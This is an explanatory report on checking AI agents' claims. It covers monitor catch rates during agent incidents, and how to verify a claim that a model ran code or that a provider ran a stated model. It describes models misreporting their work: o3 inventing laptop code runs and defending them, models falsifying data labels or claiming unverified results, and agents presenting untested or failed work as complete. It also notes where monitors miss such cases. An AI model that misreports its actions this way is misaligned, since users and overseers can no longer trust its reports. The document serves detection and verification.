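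A company with thousands of runs also needs a way to stop all related runs at once. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or type of task. It is also working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond quickly.

### Published catch and miss rates

Most of the published evidence comes from retrospective tests, in which a company applies a monitor to records of past actions. The table distinguishes these tests from alerts during real runs.

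| Monitor | Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new blocking classifier | Retrospective, on its evaluation incidents | Catches the behavior "reliably"; no rate given |
| Fable 5's hacking filters | Retrospective, on three incidents | Would have blocked all three |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Retrospective, on the same three | Would have blocked two and missed one |
| Anthropic's chain-of-thought monitors, which review runs afterward | Retrospective, on the same three | Caught two and missed one |
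| Claude Code's auto mode | Retrospective, on 52 overeager actions | Caught about 83% and missed about 17% |
| OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring | Retrospective, on the July incident | Would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI's automated reviewer | Retrospective, on runs from the July incident | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
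| OpenAI's security tools | Live | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July; no rate |
| AISI's general security monitoring | Live | One alert, three days after the first unsanctioned action; no rate |

Three incidents are too few to estimate how often a monitor catches such attacks. A monitor that misses one in five would still catch all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Companies also built or improved several of these monitors after the incidents, when they knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

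The chain-of-thought monitors missed the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic considers the most concerning of the three. A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes, so it should also receive the execution log, which records the model's actions regardless of how the reasoning describes them.

OpenAI's estimate of more than a day's warning is encouraging only together with its new response rule, because an extra alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the runs. Its staff had already received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the break-in still happened.

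The miss rate of live monitoring is hard to measure because nobody knows how many incidents the monitor missed. Even a deliberate search can miss some. Anthropic's July review, for example, found three of the company's four incidents. Operators can roughly estimate the rate by planting harmless forbidden actions in real runs and counting how many the monitor catches. They can also time how long staff take to respond. OpenAI is adding automated probes to test whether its controls work, but it has not yet published results.

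## Checking whether a model ran what it says it ran

Monitoring can catch an agent doing something it shouldn't. It is less suited to catching *fabricated tool use*, in which a model says it ran something it didn't run, because there is no action to detect. Someone who relies on the false claim may publish a measurement that nobody made or release software that nobody tested.

### Transluce's study of o3

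The best-known case appears in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which the nonprofit research lab Transluce published in April 2025. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Transluce gave it no tool for running code, so any claim by the model to have run code was false.

Transluce tested o3 with some prompts written by people and many more conversations in which AI agents posed as users and pressed it on how it had obtained its results. Transluce then searched more than 1,000 conversations for false claims. In 71 of them, o3 said it had run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT. In one, it described the laptop as a 2021 MacBook Pro and said it had copied the numbers into its answer.

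o3 also defended such claims when users questioned them. One user asked for a random 512-bit prime number, which has about 154 digits. o3 supplied a number and said it had checked it with standard tests, but the number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying mistake and said it could not recover the real prime because it had closed the program.

The laptop claims appeared in at most 7% of the conversations. The testers were trying to provoke false claims, so this figure is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. It also excludes other fabrications, such as claims to have used a code tool inside ChatGPT.

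### What may cause it

Transluce proposed several causes but did not test them separately.

One possible explanation is imitation. Language models learn from text by people, who own laptops and make copying mistakes. This fits o3's strangest claims, which gained it nothing. It told one user that it had needed a weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. A person with the same task could have said that truthfully. But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's GPT models learned from similar text, and Transluce found that they fabricated code runs less often than OpenAI's reasoning models.

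The difference may come from how OpenAI trained the reasoning models. According to OpenAI, o3 went through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for good attempts. If the grader checks only the final answer, a model that couldn't run the code can sometimes earn a reward by guessing confidently, but never by admitting that it couldn't run it. Transluce's comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two families of models also differ in other ways.

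A model that usually had a code tool during training may write as though it has one when it doesn't. Giving the model the same prompts with and without the tool would test this.

o3 may have defended its claims because it could no longer see its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's system removed o3's private reasoning from the conversation after each answer. When a user later asked how o3 had tested the number, the model's input contained the claim but no record of how o3 had produced it. Inventing an explanation was then the easiest way to continue. This doesn't explain the original claim, which o3 made while its reasoning was still available.

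There is firmer evidence that the harness can cause false reports of tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 33,583 runs by 13 mostly older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the model reported tool results although no call had run. Models were supposed to write each tool call as text, but the harness didn't stop them from writing more after the call. Some wrote a call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call.

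A harness can prevent this by stopping the model's output after each tool call. The high rates therefore apply to models in the harness used, though some models never fabricated a result even there.

### Why asking the model settles little

Asking a model whether it really ran the code is an unreliable check, because the model produces its reply in the same way as the original claim, and its input now includes that claim. o3, for example, has given detailed but false answers to such questions.

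Newer models can also stick to a false statement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld corrections. An admission isn't conclusive either, because a model may give in to a user who sounds certain.

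Questions are more useful when they prompt the model to recheck the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. When challenged, the model found that the script had assigned the known answer and that the result had not come from the integral it claimed to have calculated. A person could have found this by reading the script, without the model's help.

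OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. OpenAI calls it an early proof of concept. Even if the method works well, a user can't tell whether a particular report is accurate.

### How often 2026 tests find false reports

The published tests measure several kinds of false report, and some papers use similar terms for other problems. *StateMirror* (2026), for example, found a "hallucinated tool call" in 43.9% of 4,398 coding runs, but these were real calls based on wrong assumptions.

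*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) studied what a model reports when its tool runs but returns nothing usable. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, for facts such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The harness forced the model to call a tool and then returned a faulty result. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it blamed a rule or limitation that didn't exist. Of 688 answers, 14.1% were dishonest.

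| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Success, with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| Success, with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Success, with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| Success, without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Success, with no data | 8.1% |
| Success, cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error | 0% |
| Time-out error | 0% |

The model was honest about every failure that the tool labeled as an error. Tools should therefore return an error whenever the requested value is missing. Some of the answers counted as dishonest are mild. For example, "The balance is [REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication even though it only repeats the placeholder. This may be why redacted values had the highest rate.

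Sethi and colleagues also changed the prompt to require the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded. This reduced the dishonest share to 0.87%, and the model's statement was correct at least 99.7% of the time. The question was much easier than those Transluce's testers asked o3, because the tool result was in the model's input. None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues checked tells the model what to do when a tool fails.

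OpenAI has two tests closer to the o3 case. In the first, a model does a coding task, and OpenAI checks the model's final message for false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification or background work. In the second, the model has a task that would normally require a web search, but its search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. The table shows how many times higher the older model's failure rate was at maximum reasoning effort.

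| Comparison | Coding task | Missing search tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-6 Astra | 4 times | 10 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-6 Sol | Nearly 8 times | Nearly 16 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna against GPT-6 Luna | More than 3 times | Nearly 3 times |

These are large improvements within a few months. The last two rows come from slightly updated versions of the tests, so the table doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions its own products use to discourage it, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use.

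On a third measure, an internal hallucination benchmark, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives absolute failure rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This appears to be the test behind OpenAI's claim that Astra was a third as likely to misrepresent its own capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who say the system card gives "barely any details" about this benchmark and omits the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how precise the 4.2% is.

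For more typical work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and had an AI monitor look for misbehavior. The monitor flagged minor problems in 13.6% of tasks with Astra and 19.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says these often involve overstated confidence or success, but the category also includes unrelated behavior, so fabricated runs account for only part of these totals.

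None of these tests included a Claude model, so they can't show which company's models are most honest. A February 2026 Anthropic system card has a section called "Misrepresenting tool results", so the problem affects Anthropic's models too.

### Five checks, in order

Even a low average rate leaves open whether a particular claim is true. The steps below check one claim, starting with the cheapest.

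1. **Establish which tools existed in the session.** The harness's settings, or the request it sent to the model, list the tools. If none of them could run code, the claim is false and the check is over. This alone would have exposed all 71 of o3's laptop claims.
2. **Find the matching tool call and its result.** They should be separate items that the harness recorded, usually joined by an identifier. Code or output that appears only in the model's message is just text. A call with no result may never have run, as in Gurram's harness.
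3. **Compare the result with the claim.** The reader should check the code as well as the output, because a script can print the right number without calculating it, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did.
4. **Check the execution log.** It should show that a program started at the right time, and how long it ran.
5. **Run the code again.** This tests whether the result is right, but it can't show whether the first run took place.

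A saved file doesn't prove that the model downloaded it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that couldn't download a file, made up its contents and saved them locally under the expected name. To check a claimed download, the operator can look for the request in the proxy's log and compare the file with a fresh copy from the source.

The fourth step is necessary because a transcript can omit programs that a script started, and a chat window may shorten or hide tool calls. A transcript can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined from the July 2026 incident misreported some of the commands that had run, though every case they saw was small in scale.

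Most users of a chat product can't inspect its execution log, but they can often do the other four steps. The next section explains how cryptographic or hardware evidence can sometimes help when someone else controls the machine and its logs.

Software can do much of the second and third steps. Gurram's checker compares the logged calls, their inputs and the values in the answer with what the task required. It also reran 10,396 recorded tool calls and got the same results every time, which was possible because the simulated tools always return the same output for the same input. Human reviewers did worse without this evidence. Three people labeled 100 runs, and in eight of them the majority accepted a plausible answer from an agent that had run no tool.

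Checking live answers is harder because the correct result isn't known in advance. Gurram also tested a simple monitor that withheld suspicious answers as they came in. It did no better than withholding the same number of answers at random.

### A timing and a prime number

Suppose a model with a Python tool says that sorting a list took 0.83 seconds on average over ten runs, and that it tested 1,000,007 and found it to be prime. The table shows what the checks might find.

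| Step | The timing | The prime |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The harness's settings list a Python tool, so the run was possible | The same |
| Call and result | One call times the sort and has a matching result | No call contains the number |
| Comparison | The result is 0.83 seconds, but the code sorted the list only once | There is no result to compare |
| Execution log | The program lasted 1.1 seconds, while ten sorts would have needed about 8.3 | No program ran at the time, so the transcript isn't missing a call |
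| New run | Ten sorts on the same machine average 0.79 seconds | 1,000,007 = 29 × 34,483 |

In the first case, the model ran the code but invented the average. A reader who only repeated the timing would have found a similar figure and accepted the claim. In the second case, the model made up the test, and its answer was also wrong.

Timings vary with the machine and its other work, so a small difference between runs proves nothing. A real measurement may still mislead the user, because a program can take much longer in some sandboxes than on the user's own computer. A timing should therefore come with the machine, the input size and the number of runs.

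In the prime example, a new primality test shows whether the answer is right, which is often all the user needs, but it doesn't show whether the model ran a test. If the model had named 1,000,003, which is prime, it could have been guessing. Near a number *N*, about one whole number in ln *N* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so around a million about one in 14 is prime. A guesser can easily avoid multiples of 2, 3 and 5, which raises the chance of naming a prime to about 27%.

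For the 512-bit number that o3's user requested, the same calculation gives a chance of about one in 95. A correct answer of that size would therefore be fairly good evidence that a program found the number, unless the model reproduced a published prime.

Programs usually check whether a large number is prime with the Miller–Rabin test, which never rejects a prime. Each round uses a randomly chosen value, and a composite number has at most a one-in-four chance of passing. Its chance of passing 40 rounds is therefore less than one in 10²⁴. If a model reports that a composite number passed 40 rounds, then almost certainly it ran no such test, tested a different number or used faulty code.

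### Tests that pass because they never ran

A coding agent can report that all tests pass when some never ran, often because the sandbox blocks a network connection or system function they need. If the test program prints "212 passed, 38 skipped" and the agent reports only that everything passed, comparing its report with the output reveals the omission.

The omission is harder to find when a test ends early without an error, because many test programs count that as a pass. According to OpenAI's instructions for agents working on Codex's own code, some tests exit early when the sandbox has no network access, because the developers who wrote them knew the tests could not work there. An agent can then honestly repeat the test program's summary and still give the user a false impression.

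When a test needs access that the sandbox blocks, developers can make it report that it was skipped and why. They should then run it in a separate environment that has the necessary access, which is safer than opening the agent's sandbox. To find out whether a test really runs, a developer can make a disposable copy of the project and break the feature the test covers. If the test still passes, it isn't checking that feature.

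An agent may also present work as finished although its tools failed. In OpenAI's tests with unreliable tools, GPT-5.6 Sol often recognized in its reasoning that a tool was unavailable and planned to disclose this, but sometimes still presented unverified work as complete in its final answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases, so the final answer needs to be checked separately against the tool results.

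### Work promised for later

When a model promises to continue working in the background, there is no result to check yet. A model does nothing between messages unless a program calls it again, so the user can ask which program will do that, and then look for a scheduled task or a running process in the product itself.

Unsupported promises seem to be getting rarer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made them much less often than GPT-5.5, although each figure in one set of tests is based on only two to five cases. In those cases, the model's reasoning often included a plan to avoid such promises, but the answer still contained a subtle one.

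Some products now let a model do promised work after a session ends. OpenAI describes its Dots as always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer. An ordinary chat session may not allow this, even with the same model. If the user can't find a scheduled task or running process, it is safest to have the model do the work before the session ends.

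## Verifying a computation done on another machine

An execution log is less convincing when the person reporting what ran also controls the machine that stores the log. For example, a company may rent a server for a simulation, or pay a provider that says it runs a particular model. The company may want to know whether the result is correct, whether the stated program produced it, and whether that program ran on the stated machine at the stated time.

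Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a faulty program gives a wrong result even when it is run faithfully. Most users only need the result to be correct, which is often the easiest thing to check. Timings, such as the 0.83 seconds in the previous section, are an exception because they depend on the machine.

### Results that are easier to check than to find

On 19 September, Weis found the two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit challenge number with Claude's help, and he published them in *RSA-896* (2026). The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026). A GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year, so an average of about 1,100 processors must have been running at once.

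Anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors, which takes a laptop a small fraction of a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 = 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. This check rules out most wrong pairs, and the full multiplication rules out the rest. The Miller–Rabin test from the previous section can then confirm that both factors are prime.

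Multiplying the factors doesn't show that Claude helped, how long the search took or which machines ran it. Someone who only wants the factors can ignore this, but any estimate of the computing needed to break an 896-bit key depends on the reported time and machines.

Many everyday results are also easy to check. A program can quickly confirm that a timetable has no clashes, or that a sorted list is in order and contains the original items. Claims that no solution exists, or that no better one exists, need a proof and are usually much harder to check.

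### Proofs that a small program can check

Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a program to check every step, so the reader doesn't have to trust the proof's author, whether a person or a model. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

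They followed four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims.

1. **The formal statement must say what people think it says.** Xena gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined the statement.
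2. **The code must compile.** Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof file.
3. **The code must prove that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **The proof must be valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

A proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement. In October 2026, OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For one paper on a conjecture open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

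Compiling someone else's Lean code can also be dangerous, because the code can run commands on the computer that compiles it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine 13 million lines of AI-written Lean, he put them in a sandbox before trying to compile them. For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers in the fourth step read an export that contains the raw proof and no executable code.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the checker nanoda took about 28 minutes to check this export on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. He also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, an author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom and derive it in one line.

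Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model worked on the proof. This matters little here, because he published the files and their hashes, and anyone with about 50 GB of memory can repeat the fastest check. In his log, he also separated rejections from checks that reached no verdict. When older versions of two checkers stopped because they didn't support one feature of the proof, he counted this as neither a pass nor a failure.

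The remaining risk is a flaw in the checkers. Lean's developers call its official checker the kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a 2026 spike in flaws found in this checker and others, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless asked to.

Lean now comes with four additional proof checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Lean's official checker verified this proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a flaw, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, because the same flaw is unlikely to affect both versions.

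### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Some calculations can be checked with a quick random test even when they have no formal proof. Matrix multiplication is a useful example because it makes up much of scientific computing and most of the computation in running a language model.

Suppose a provider multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices (grids of numbers), *A* and *B*, and returns *C* as the product. The schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications, so recomputing the product for *n* = 10,000 takes 10¹² multiplications. Freivalds' test checks *C* without recomputing the product.

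1. After receiving *C*, the user picks a list *r* of *n* random zeros and ones.
2. The user multiplies *B* by *r*, and then *A* by the result, which gives *A*(*Br*).
3. The user multiplies *C* by *r*.
4. If the two answers differ, *C* is wrong. If they agree, the user repeats the test with a new *r*.

Each round multiplies a grid by a list three times, and each time takes *n*² multiplications. For *n* = 10,000, that is 3 × 10⁸ multiplications per round and 6 × 10⁹ for 20 rounds, about 170 times fewer than recomputing the product would take.

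One round of the check can miss an error. Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (1, 1), the user gets (41, 93) from *A* and *B* but (41, 94) from *C*, which exposes the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43). The wrong entry affects the result only when the second entry of *r* is 1, so one round catches this error half the time.

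The same reasoning covers larger grids and any number of errors. Each wrong entry in *C* is multiplied by one entry of *r*. Once the other entries of *r* are fixed, at most one of that entry's two possible values can hide the error. A wrong product therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one round, and at most a 2⁻²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of passing 20 independent rounds. Drawing each entry of *r* from a million values instead of two gives a similar bound in a single round.

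The provider must not know *r* before delivering *C*, or it could construct a wrong answer that passes. The arithmetic must also be exact, as it is with whole numbers. Computers usually round fractions after each step, so *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* can differ slightly even when the provider computed *C* honestly. The user can allow a small difference, but then a small error can pass, and the 2⁻²⁰ bound no longer applies.

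### Running the program again

If there is no quicker way to check a result, the user can run the program again and compare the outputs. This works best when the program gives the same output every time, as Alpöge's code did for the people who compiled it. To reproduce the output, the user needs the same code, input, library versions and random seed (the number that determines a program's "random" choices), and the program must not depend on the clock or on live web pages.

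A second run takes as much computation as the first, so a user with many jobs may repeat only a random sample. If a provider falsifies 1% of its jobs, a user who repeats 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false result (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if the provider falsifies only the one result that matters, a random sample will probably miss it.

As with a model's claims about what it ran, a matching second run doesn't prove that the first took place, because the provider could have copied the output from someone else. It also doesn't prove that the output is correct, because any fault in the program appears in both runs.

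### Why a model's output varies

Language models are difficult to rerun exactly. Most services choose each *token*, a word or part of a word, partly at random, but repeating the same random choices doesn't guarantee the same output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model was given the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the most likely token was always chosen.

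The main cause is rounding. With about 16 significant digits, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because the 1 is lost when added to such a large number. The order of addition therefore affects the result, and on a busy server that order can depend on how many other users' requests the machine is processing. The differences are normally tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that token.

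Different graphics processors and software versions also add numbers in different orders. In *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their parts, other users' requests can affect which parts handle a token.

Developers can remove much of this variation by using calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the server's load. A second run on the same type of device, with the same model and software, then matches the first exactly. Karvonen and colleagues still expect statistical checks to be necessary, because providers use different hardware and software.

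### Checking which model a provider ran

A provider can save money by secretly running a smaller model, or a *quantized* copy that stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. A bug can have a similar effect. Karvonen and colleagues mention one at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks.

Published checks rely on the fact that a model generates text one token at a time but can process finished text all at once. A verifier with its own copy of the model can therefore check an answer faster than the provider generated it. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times in practice, while *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports up to 100 times.

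Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the provider send a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer.

1. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer. Large values vary least with rounding.
2. It packs them into 258 bytes and sends them with the text.
3. The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the prompt and the text, and computes the same values.
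4. It rejects the answer if the values differ by more than set limits. One limit is that at most 38 of the 128 may differ in their exponent, which sets a number's rough size.

In tests on several types of hardware, honest runs differed in at most 28 values. Secretly adding an instruction to the prompt changed at least 67, even when the instruction was only a few words long, and using a different model changed at least 125. Ong and colleagues therefore report no false alarms and no misses. They set the limits after examining the errors in the honest runs, which partly explains the lack of false alarms. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is more convincing evidence that the method can distinguish honest runs from altered ones.

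TOPLOC has a serious gap, which the paper acknowledges. A provider can have a smaller model write the answer, run the stated model over it once, and send a valid fingerprint. The fingerprint shows that the stated model processed the text, but not that it chose the words. The method may also miss small changes to the prompt or slight retraining of the model.

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. Many services give every possible token a score, add random noise to each score and pick the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched.

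When the tokens differ, the verifier measures how far its total for the provider's token falls below its total for its own token. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.42 for "blue" and 7.41 for "gray". If the provider returned "gray", rounding could explain the difference. If it returned a word with a total of 4.1, the gap of 3.32 counts as evidence against the provider. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens, capping each gap so that a single odd one can't dominate the average.

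Karvonen and colleagues also tested Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed internal values and sends 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprints. They measured success by AUC, a score where 1 means the method perfectly separates honest from dishonest output and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. They considered only settings with at most 1% false alarms.

| Check | Deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|
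| TOPLOC | Another model or an altered prompt | No misses and no false alarms in the tests |
| TOPLOC | 8-bit instead of 16-bit calculation | Detectable in early tests, but only by a small margin |
| Token-DiFR | Model quantized to 4 bits | AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens |
| Token-DiFR | 8-bit storage of the model's working memory | Usually needs 1,000–5,000 tokens |
| Token-DiFR | Slightly more random choice of tokens | Missed for one of three models when the honest hardware varied |
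| Activation-DiFR | Model quantized to 4 bits | AUC above 0.999 with 2 tokens |

The verifier could detect the missed case when it used the same hardware and software as the provider, or when it gave more weight to rare large gaps. Honest providers can also look suspicious. For one model, a different but legitimate software package produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit storage, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main results. A user has to decide beforehand which differences to accept.

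At a 1% false-alarm rate, 1,000 checks of an honest provider produce about ten alarms, so a single alarm is a reason to test more output before accusing the provider.

INTELLECT-2 was trained partly on computers that its developers didn't control, and they used TOPLOC to check the work done there. Contributors received rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work, and didn't know which of their outputs the developers would check.

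The verifier needs a copy of the model, so ordinary customers can use these methods only with models whose weights are public. For a closed model, they would have to rely on an auditor with access. Even a perfect match shows only which model wrote the text. When o3 said it had run code on its own laptop, such a check would have confirmed that o3 wrote the sentence but not detected that the claim was false.

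### Proofs of execution

A cryptographic proof can show that a stated program gives a stated output without the user rerunning the program. A *zero-knowledge* proof also keeps chosen inputs secret, so a company could prove which model it ran without revealing the model's weights.

1. Software translates the program into equations that describe every step.
2. The provider runs the program and records all the intermediate values.
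3. It encodes the values as polynomials and publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the values without revealing them.
4. A hash of the commitment determines random points at which to test the polynomials, so the provider can't simply choose convenient ones.
5. The provider reveals the polynomials' values at those points, with evidence that they match the commitment.
6. The user checks that the equations hold there.

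As in Freivalds' test, the verifier makes a few random checks instead of repeating the whole calculation. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and the point is chosen at random from 2⁶¹ possibilities, a false record has less than a one in two trillion chance of passing. Designers of real systems aim for much smaller odds, because a dishonest provider can try many commitments until one leads to points where the false record passes.

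Making the proof takes a very long time for a language model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needed 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. A 2025 system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. By comparison, TOPLOC adds about 0.26 milliseconds per token. Faster proof systems may have appeared since, but they would have to be orders of magnitude faster to match TOPLOC.

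Ong and colleagues describe zkLLM's 803 seconds as the time to check a proof. Karvonen and colleagues read it as the time to make one, which is more plausible because these systems are usually designed to make checking much faster than proving. Both papers calculate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days for the commitments and another 18 days for the second stage. These estimates are probably too high, because a provider could reuse its commitment to the model and prove a single pass over the finished text. Even so, a proof that takes many minutes is impractical for a chat service.

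For a short calculation with a valuable result, such as the winner of a sealed auction, the overhead of a proof may be acceptable. The proof covers exactly the program that the equations describe, including its mistakes. It does not show whether the inputs were true, or where or when the program ran.

### Signed and hash-linked logs

Evidence of when and where a computation ran has to come from a record made at the time. For example, a server that hashes `note.txt` for a customer can record the job in a *signed log*. A signature made with a private key shows who made the record, and hash links between entries reveal later changes.

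1. The recorder writes an entry with the time, the exit code, and hashes of the program, its input and its output.
2. It hashes the entry together with the hash of the previous entry.
3. At regular intervals, it signs the newest hash and sends it to a *witness*, someone outside the provider's control.
4. A customer who later receives the log recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, and compares the newest hash with the witness's copy.

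Changing the third of 1,000 log entries changes its hash and the hashes of the 997 entries after it. A witness is necessary because a provider that holds the only copy of the log can change an entry, recompute its hash and every later one, and sign the log again. The provider could also show different logs to different customers, who would find out only by comparing hashes.

Hashing and signing take very little computation, so the method suits routine use. But a dishonest recorder, or anyone who steals the signing key, can still sign an entry for a run that never happened or leave out a run that did.

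The time in an entry comes from the recorder's own clock. A customer can narrow down when the entry was made by sending the recorder a fresh random number to include in it. The recorder must have made the entry after receiving the number, and the witness's dated copy of the hash shows that the entry existed by the time the witness received it. If the customer sends the number at 14:00 and the witness receives the hash at 14:05, the recorder made the entry in those five minutes. The program itself could have run earlier.

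### Hardware attestation

Attestation reduces the need to trust the machine's owner, because a chip signs the statement with a key that the owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the key with a certificate.

1. The customer sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. As the machine loads each piece of software, protected hardware or firmware hashes it and combines the hash with the earlier ones, as in a hash-linked log.
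3. The chip signs the combined hash and the customer's number.
4. The customer checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, and makes sure that the manufacturer hasn't revoked it.
5. The customer compares the combined hash with the value that the expected software should give.

The attested program can connect a result to this statement by creating a new signing key, having the chip include the public half in the statement, and signing its output with the private half. The customer then knows that the output came from software that has the private half.

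The customer also has to know which software the expected hash represents. The safest way to find out is to compile the published source code and check that the hash matches, which requires a build process that produces identical files every time. Otherwise, the customer has to trust whoever published the hash.

The hash identifies the software the machine loaded, but the machine may later do something else. If an attacker exploits a flaw to take over a program after it starts, the hash stays the same. Similarly, in an agent's sandbox, attesting the Python interpreter doesn't identify a script the model writes an hour later, unless the attested software also hashes and reports each script.

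Signing a statement takes very little time. The larger delay usually comes from running the program in protected, encrypted memory, which slows programs that move a lot of data in and out. Developers should measure this delay on their own programs.

The owner's physical access is also a weakness. Researchers have extracted attestation keys by attaching equipment to a server's memory, and anyone with such a key can sign false statements from another machine. A customer who rents a server must therefore still trust the people who can open its case. A valid signature also doesn't prove where the chip is, because a machine elsewhere can forward the customer's questions to the chip.

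The customer can check that the list is sorted without attestation. To verify the 0.83-second timing, the customer could ask for an attested program that runs the sort, reads a clock the machine's owner can't adjust, and signs the result. This is much stronger evidence than a log entry, but it takes far more work than most timings are worth.

### What each method proves

| Method | What it proves | Whom or what the user must trust | What it leaves unproved |
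|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the factors | The factors are right | The user's own arithmetic | Who found them, how and at what cost |
| Checking a Lean proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The checkers, and the people who examined the statement | Who or what wrote the proof |
| Freivalds' test, 20 rounds | The product is right, with an error chance of at most 2⁻²⁰ | The user's random numbers and exact arithmetic | Which program produced it, where and when |
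| Running the program again | The program gives this output | The user's own machine and copy of the software | That the provider ran it, and that the program is right |
| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | The internal values fit the stated model and text | The verifier's copy of the model | That the model chose the words, and that they are true |
| Token-DiFR | The words fit the stated model, settings and seed, within a tolerance | The verifier's copy of the model, and a seed the provider didn't choose | Small deviations, and whether the words are true |
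| Zero-knowledge proof | The stated program gives this output for the committed inputs | The cryptography, and the software that writes and checks the equations | That the program and inputs are right, and where and when it ran |
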